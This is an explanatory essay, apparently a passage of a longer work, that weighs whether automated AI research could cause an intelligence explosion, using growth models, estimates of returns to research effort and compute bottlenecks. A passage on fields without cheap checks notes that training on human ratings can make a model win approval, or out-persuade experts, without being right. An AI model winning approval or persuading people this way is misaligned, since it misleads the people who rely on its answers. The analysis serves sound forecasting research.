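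LeCun does not rule out machines that reach or exceed human level. If he is right, engineers need a different method, and the record of language models is weaker evidence of how soon they will have AI+. But AI research is mostly reading, writing code and interpreting numbers, so a system with a poor grasp of the physical world might be very good at it, and might even help find the method LeCun wants.

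### Fields without cheap checks

The objection about human grading is hardest to answer where nobody can check an answer quickly. An AI that proposes a drug against ageing might have to wait decades to learn whether the drug works, however fast the AI thinks. Transformer mentions self-driving cars, whose developers used methods similar to those behind AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that mastered chess in hours. The cars took many years to develop because they could not learn by crashing millions of times on real roads.

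In other fields there may never be an agreed way to check an answer. A government that follows an economist's advice doesn't find out what would have happened otherwise, and philosophers still dispute questions that are more than 2,000 years old. In these fields developers depend on human raters, who may prefer an answer because it is confident and well written. Training will then make the model better at winning their approval, but not necessarily at being right. The raters might score a model far above human level even though its judgement hadn't improved, and they would have no way of noticing.

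A personal blog post, *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, applies this to science and predicts that AI will match professional researchers but not surpass them. Its title refers to AI researcher Richard Sutton's idea that the world is always larger than any dataset. The post argues that experiments are slow, that testing new network designs takes enormous compute, and that the most important ideas came from seeing a problem in a new way. Such moments are rare, so a system that learns from past examples has few of them to use. The post also argues that there is no superhuman version of asking the right question.

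Slow experiments would limit any researcher, human or artificial, so they are no reason for AI to stop at human level in particular. The claim about ideas would also apply to human researchers, who learn from past examples too, yet some of them find good questions much more often than others. An AI that found them twice as often as the best human would be a superhuman researcher in the relevant sense. The post acknowledges that a thousand copies running in parallel might come across remarkable ideas more often by covering more ground. However, nobody knows how to score a research question when someone first asks it, so finding good questions is harder to train than solving problems.

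### Superhuman results outside games

Results from 2026 fit the view that training on human data does not cap AI at human level where answers can be checked well. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, including some from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They could not have copied solutions that nobody had found, although a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution in an old journal. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

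*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that one could describe such work as human techniques applied faster and more persistently, but replies that students often surpass their teachers this way. It also judges that, when its note was written, AI skills were not yet general enough to beat the best humans at the most visionary research. The 2026 results are much better evidence about whether AI can solve open problems than about whether it can invent a new branch of mathematics.

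Persuasion is a useful contrast because it has no proof checker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. So a system that learned mostly from human text can outperform experts at a skill that seems distinctively human. Pooling may explain part of this, since a model can draw on far more facts and arguments than any one debater. But persuasion is also easy to measure, for example by whether people donate. And we would expect training that rewards approval to produce an AI that persuades people better than experts do, so the result makes human grading look less reliable as a guide to whether an AI is right.

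Results in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in economic policy. A researcher can train a small network with a new method and find out within hours, fairly objectively, whether it learns faster. But some methods that work in small networks fail in large ones, and it can take years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Training AI on results could therefore make it superhuman at running and improving experiments well before it is superhuman at deciding which research to do.

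## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

If AI becomes better than people at AI research, each new system would be a better researcher than the last. But it would also face a harder problem, because earlier systems would already have found the easier improvements. The chain would speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers assumes that builders' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of making further improvements. According to his proportionality thesis, an increase in a designer's intelligence always increases its ability to design intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. If people can build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

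If the thesis is false, the gains shrink from one generation to the next, and the result depends on how quickly they shrink. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the chain never gets more than about 21 percent beyond its starting point. If each gain is instead 10 percent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total gain grows without limit, although the chain takes about 620 generations to double its starting level. The chain might therefore stall near human level, or it might continue slowly.

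Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He remarks that fairly small differences in design ability among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this argument. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so the thesis could have been true then and false many generations later. Second, Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't help, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything,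 or that his own design ability was only slightly above average, given what he achieved with it.

Both criticisms are sound. They leave the thesis without support, but they do not show that it is false.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even steady exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. Thorstad argues that faster growth would be extraordinary, though he does not claim it is physically impossible, and that its advocates have not provided the strong evidence they need. Someone could accept this argument and still expect a long chain of successors that improves at a steady or falling pace.

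### Good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. His best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in several industries. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell 18-fold. Manufacturers kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

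Thorstad cites two more examples from other studies. Drug companies won approval in the United States for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields per acre grew 15 percent more slowly.

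AI systems doing research would face this problem too, because the ideas that remain are harder for anyone to find. Thorstad allows one exception, for the part of the difficulty that comes from having to learn more and more before contributing anything new, because AI is good at handling large amounts of knowledge.

This evidence shows that a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. Chips kept improving at the same pace because the research effort grew, and it would also grow in a chain of successors, because better AI provides more and better researchers. Whether progress slows therefore depends on how much harder the research gets compared with how much the improvements add to the workforce. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings, or roughly a two-million-fold improvement, and the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep up that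 pace. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to the improvement in chips, it would have grown far more than 18-fold. It didn't because better chips don't produce chip designers, whereas better AI might produce AI researchers.

*Summary* (Harris, 2024) outlined Thorstad's paper on an online forum, where several readers raised similar objections. The AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla pointed out that standard models of economic growth assume strongly diminishing returns to research and still predict accelerating growth if AI can replace most workers and society can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, only one of five reasons for doubt, and that he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons. He also said that Sevilla's point was about the economy, not machine intelligence.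 But the mathematics is the same in both cases, and it shows that falling research productivity does not by itself rule out accelerating progress.

Another reader argued that humans must be close to the stupidest beings that could design something smarter than themselves, since even their modest talent for research just happens to carry over from simpler abilities, such as using basic tools and understanding one another. This is a reason to think that much better designers are possible, but it doesn't show that their advantage would grow as fast as the difficulty of the problems.

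### Whether intelligence keeps up with hardware

Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he finds implausible. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly.

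These results depend on the scale used. The formula for expected scores in chess multiplies a player's odds by ten for every 400 rating points gained, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and neither is the true measure of its intelligence. Thorstad could fairly reply that his opponents have to name a measure on which intelligence does grow quickly and explain why growth on that measure would make AI better at designing AI.

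One way to meet it is to stop measuring intelligence and ask how much AI research a better system can do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes a step in this direction with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of this effort a further improvement takes. The equation is hard to dispute, but the result depends on what one assumes about the two quantities. In Bostrom's fastest-growing example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. According to Harris, Bostrom relied on the idea that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months.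 But Bloom and colleagues found that the effort had been growing rapidly. Each improvement was therefore becoming harder to make, and Bostrom's figures are too optimistic.

### A model of the feedback

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an invented example to explain how the two effects compete. One AI runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies.

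Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The two copies then need three months to write the next six papers, and the four copies that follow need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two copies need a month and a half to write three papers, and the four copies need just over a month for the next doubling. Progress then speeds up, even though every doubling takes more work than the one before. If each doubling took exactly twice as much work as the last, the pace would stay the same.

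Economists use a more general version of this model, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

Growth here means percentage growth. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make about 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29 percent with the same number of researchers.

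As long as people do the research, L depends on how many of them developers hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L depends on A. If the same chips can run twice as many equally good researchers whenever efficiency doubles, L is proportional to A, and one can replace L with A in the formula:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

A doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate. The larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the harder problems multiply it by 2^(−β). Researchers usually compare the two effects with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

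If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) times as long as the last, or about 7 percent less time. If λ is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 2^(0.15) times as long as the last, or about 11 percent more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Its last row also assumes that research labour stays fixed even as AI improves.

| Case (β = 0.5) | Tenth doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
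|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 | 3 months | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| λ = 0.5, r = 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| λ = 0.35, r = 0.7 | 15 months | 8.3 years | 32 years |
| Research labour stays fixed | 11 years | 37 years | More than 1,200 years |

If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, until further improvements come too slowly to matter. This does not mean that the chain stops at human level, or at any other level. With r = 0.7, efficiency still grows a thousandfold in 8.3 years, much faster than with a fixed workforce. The formula does not include human level, so if the chain stops there, it must be for a reason the model leaves out, such as a ceiling on what software can do.

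How quickly progress speeds up or slows down depends on the difference between λ and β, not on r alone. Forethought also works out a case with r = 0.7 that leaves out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to about 1.43. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, instead of 11 percent. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress becomes much slower.

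Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r differently, for the exponent 1 + λ − β. This is the exponent on A in the formula for A's absolute rate of change, which is the growth rate times A. Both definitions put the dividing line at 1, but other values are not interchangeable. The two examples with r = 1.2 and r = 0.7 have values of 1.1 and 0.85 on Ord's definition. Ord notes that when his exponent is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but faster than linear. With an exponent of one half, for example, A grows with the square of time.

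Above the dividing line, the formula makes A infinite at a definite date, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, this happens after about seven and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because some limit would prevent it. He also shows that the infinity is partly an artefact of the formula. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, for example, progress keeps accelerating but A is finite at every date.

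### More researchers or smarter ones

The model assumes that more efficient AI means more research labour, which is straightforward if A measures how efficiently AI *runs*. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, but the copies are no smarter. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that the important work of modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

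If A instead measures how efficiently developers *train* AI, a higher A means the same compute produces a more capable system. Chan, Winter and colleagues treat this as a separate case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). To get the same formula, they have to assume that a system trained with twice the efficiency does as much research as two of the earlier systems, which they call potentially questionable. This could underestimate the new system, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. It could also overestimate the new system if the extra ability is of little use in research.

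Even if r is well above 1, all the progress could consist of making AI cheaper to run, which would produce a rapidly growing population of systems at the same level instead of a chain of ever smarter ones. These systems would probably also find better training methods, since developers look for both kinds of improvement and the same research often helps with both, but the formula does not guarantee it.

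The model also distinguishes growth that has *accelerated*, meaning it has moved to a higher rate, from growth that is *accelerating*, meaning its rate keeps rising. Thorstad insists on this distinction in his replies to Harris's readers. Full automation of AI research could cause a large jump in the growth rate whatever the value of r, because there would suddenly be many more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day's work by a human researcher corresponds to about 500,000 tokens, this is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in each direction, while leading developers currently employ thousands.

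A thousandfold increase in L would raise the growth rate about 63-fold if λ is 0.6 and 11-fold if it is 0.35. These figures apply the formula to a far larger increase than economists have observed, and they leave out the need for experiments. Forethought guesses that efficiency might go from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two. It also warns that the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of human thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. If r is below 1, progress would slow after the jump but could stay faster than today for some time.

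### The human precedent

People have been part of a similar feedback loop. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer examined population growth over the last million years. As Ord describes the result, the growth rate rose substantially and was roughly proportional to the population at each time. A natural explanation is that more people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. Growth accelerated, although each improvement may well have been getting harder to find.

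The acceleration did not last. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019, as Thorstad notes, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He uses the case to warn against assuming that rapid growth will continue indefinitely.

The warning is justified, but the slowdown happened because people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to a faster-growing population. Technology itself continued to improve, and the world could feed far more people than before. Developers can turn more efficient AI into more AI workers by running more copies, so this link in the loop is unlikely to break in the same way, though other links might.

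### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because λ and β also apply to human researchers. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, then the growth in research effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty. In the formula, this means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

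r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If research effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

Computer chips have a high r by this measure, even though they are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Their 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort, or about four doublings, so r was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, though these may be somewhat too high. The chip figures cover spending on equipment as well as labour, so progress would presumably have been slower if only the number of researchers had grown.

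For software, Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI compared the efficiency of algorithms with the number of researchers in each field:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Satisfiability (choosing "true" or "false" so that all conditions hold) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |

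Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI, but even its range, 0.8 to 2.4, does not exclude a slowing chain. They also give a much rougher r of about 4 for algorithms in general. It is based on a typical algorithm for large problems improving by 28 percent a year while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year.

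Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers. Most of the estimates cover only one kind of efficiency, so they leave out gains from improving a model after its main training and don't fully count new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission might double r, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. But computing power was growing in all of these fields, which may have made many of the discoveries possible. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments rest on judgement rather than measurement, and the final range includes values on both sides of the dividing line.

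*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Ho and Whitfill, gives newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies entirely above 1. They warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments to replace them.

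### How much acceleration the estimates imply

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would become if these central values were right and nothing else slowed it. They averaged the three subfields and obtained λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as a recent estimate of software improvements in training efficiency suggests, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

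A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number should less than double progress. Ord, like Jones, takes λ to be at most 1. One possible explanation is that developers bought more computers while they hired more researchers, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers was made possible by the computers.

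The history of steady growth mainly determines the ratio of λ to β and says much less about either number separately. Keeping the same ratio, about 1.4, but lowering λ makes the acceleration more gradual:

| λ | β | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | About 1.5 years |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | About 2 years |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | About 3 years |

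All three are still dramatic accelerations. The uncertainty about r matters more, because there would be no acceleration if r were slightly below 1.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated. The most important reason it could be lower is again computing power. Some discoveries help much only at large scale. The transformer, for example, improves performance far more when developers train with a lot of compute than when they use little. Researchers who could no longer count on more compute every year might make fewer such discoveries. But most estimates leave out improvements after pretraining, and counting these would raise r. Counting authors could bias the estimates either way, since people in neighbouring fields also contribute ideas. The formula itself may also fail, because economists have tested it on growth of a few percent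 a year and here it has to describe growth many times faster.

Nobody expects r to stay above 1 forever. A fixed stock of chips can do only so much however good the software is, and at that limit r would be zero. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, which is about 20 to 53 doublings, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. At the lower end, a chain that doubled its efficiency in every generation would have only about twenty generations. At the upper end, it could go far beyond anything resembling human ability. Past values of r don't show how far away the limit is, because r can stay high until shortly before progress stops.

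### A more general condition

The condition that r is above 1 assumes that AI already does all the research and that research labour grows in exact proportion to efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues drop both assumptions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the input raises the output by 0.5 percent.

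They follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. Holding human labour and compute fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

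The first factor is r. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. If the second and third factors multiply to 1, the condition is the same as before.

As long as people still do much of the research, the second factor may be small. Suppose that r is 1.4, that capability rises in proportion to efficiency, and that each 1 percent gain in capability adds only 0.5 percent to the research effort. The product is then 1.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so progress does not accelerate by itself, even though r is above 1. It would once the second factor passed about 0.71. Progress could also accelerate with r below 1 if a small gain in capability made AI much more useful in research. In a rough calculation with public data, Cunningham and colleagues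 find that the product is probably still below 1 but rising.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another. Multiplying the factors also removes part of this difficulty. Suppose one researcher measures capability with a score and another uses the square of that score. When algorithms improve by 1 percent, the second score rises by twice as large a percentage as the first. But a 1 percent rise in the second score adds only half as much research effort as a 1 percent rise in the first. These differences cancel, so both researchers get the same answer about whether algorithms will keep improving faster and faster. They may still disagree about whether capability is accelerating, because that depends on the scale.

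The first factor is still hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues count both people and the computers used for experiments as inputs to research. They assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year and use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has too, which makes r about 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

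Even if the product passed 1, AI might not improve at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that people value elsewhere. Only the narrow abilities are part of the loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI made little progress at, say, running a hospital. Chalmers faced the same gap between the capacity G, which the chain increases, and the capacity H, which people care about. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, though they note that narrow progress might spill over into broad abilities, for example if AI discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

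Acceleration may also be temporary, because the factors can change as AI improves. Some parts of the work have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed, no matter how clever the AI that writes it is. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of AI development than with others, and so to produce spurts of growth. A product above 1 would show that the chain is speeding up now, but not how long that will last.

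Better AI also earns money, which developers can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add terms for this to the condition for acceleration, so an AI industry could speed up even if its software alone could not. This loop is slower, since building a chip factory takes much longer than copying a program. Still, a chain with r below 1 may slow down less than the formula for a fixed stock of chips implies.

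## What could hold the chain back

The growth formula includes only research labour, which AI could supply in enormous quantities. But researchers also need computers for their experiments, some of their work may be beyond AI, and some steps take months no matter how many researchers there are. People may also decide to stop building better systems. Each of these limits could slow the chain, and some could end it.

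### Computers for experiments

Testing an idea for a better training method takes chips. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Or they might get by with fewer experiments, by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because a second left shoe is no use without a second right one. A common formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L equally important at the start, is

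F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute does not. Effort starts at 1, and the rows for 0 and 1 are limiting cases of the formula.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
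| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this implies for AI that does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips makes no difference in the long run, and progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. They find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion. If σ is exactly 1 and both inputs are equally important, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

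To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so how strongly the companies shifted towards computing indicates how well it replaces people. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

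Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version. Researchers may not need computing as such, but experiments close in size to the largest current models. A company can run about

x × (research compute / compute for one frontier training run)

such experiments, where x allows for what it can learn from smaller tests. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one of these experiments rose faster than wages, even though computing itself became cheaper. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this version, extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments.

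The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year: 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

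Even if the second version is right, x may change. If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. AI that got better at learning from smaller experiments would loosen the limit without new hardware. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and think that more research might improve these methods.

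Such extrapolation has gone wrong before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used experiments on small models to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between a larger network and more training text. They recommended too little text, partly because their models were so small. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that network size and training text should grow at the same rate. A human or AI researcher limited to small experiments risks making more such mistakes.

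### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Some improvements in algorithms may depend on more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and attributed hardly any of this gain to methods whose advantage grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion.

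The researchers started with a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference each. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern design should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network transformers replaced. When the researchers tested all the changes together, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding improvements measured by other researchers still gave less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, so most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

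Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 to reach a better one. When they extended this trend to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two make up 88 percent of the gain.

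The extrapolation is very long, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, though, part of what looks like steady invention is growth in compute. Suppose developers had trained larger transformers every year after 2017 without improving the design. Algorithms would be no better than the first transformer, but they would still seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale.

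This matters for a chain that runs on a fixed stock of chips, because past progress would then be a poor guide to how quickly its algorithms would improve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing until developers get more compute. In this extreme case, the limit would stop a software-only chain no matter how many brilliant researchers it had.

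But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for such methods. While compute was growing severalfold a year, developers had little reason to perfect small training runs. AI researchers who could not expect more chips would have a strong reason to do so, as university laboratories with small budgets do to some extent today. Nobody knows how many methods for improving small runs remain to be found. The transformer's history is good evidence that a shortage of compute would slow progress in algorithms, but weak evidence that progress would stop.

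### Chips, power and money

The stock of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs can keep growing faster than total capacity only by taking a larger share of it each year or by running for longer. New capacity needs power stations and grid connections as well as chip factories.

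Money sets a limit too. Suppose spending on AI started at a tenth of a percent of everything the world produces and tripled every year. After six years it would reach 73 percent, which would be impossible unless AI had made the economy far larger in the meantime. AI companies' revenues have been roughly tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors still finance much of their spending. If investors came to expect less from AI, funding could run short long before the economy ran out of resources.

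In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about his series on AI and compute, Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, likewise argues that progress depends too much on growing compute to become a self-sustaining feedback loop. The Epoch Capabilities Index has since continued to rise at about the same rate, up to September 2026, but compute was still growing quickly.

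If chip production slowed, companies would keep the chips they have, researchers would still find better ways to use them, and factories would go on making more. So limits on supply can turn a rapid chain into a slow one, but they are unlikely to end it unless Gundlach and colleagues' pattern holds in its most extreme form.

### Work that AI cannot do

Suppose AI can speed up nine tenths of a research project but not the last tenth, perhaps because it requires judgement that AI lacks. If the project used to take ten months, people still need one month for their part. The whole project can therefore go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. More generally, if h is the share of the original time that AI can't reduce and s is how much faster it makes the rest,

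overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If h, the share of the project's original time that is not sped up, is one tenth, then making the rest 10 times faster speeds up the project 5.3 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds it up 9.2 times. The project can never become more than 10 times faster, however fast the rest gets.

This limits the chain's speed but does not stop it. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would produce as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade, without changing the shape of the curve. To keep accelerating, however, AI would have to take over more and more of the remaining tenth.

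*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process. In the model, each 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises the research that AI can do per unit of compute by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ (mu) percent. If μ is zero, AI becomes more efficient but never learns to do anything new, so people remain the bottleneck. If μ is 1, the human-only share halves whenever the technology improves twofold. A share that started at a tenth would fall to a twentieth and then a fortieth, and the highest possible speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Whether progress accelerated would depend on whether the share shrank fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

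Chan and colleagues also cite a model of software and hardware research in which sufficiently fast automation leads to an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But they say researchers have no data on which tasks these will be or how much they will slow the rest.

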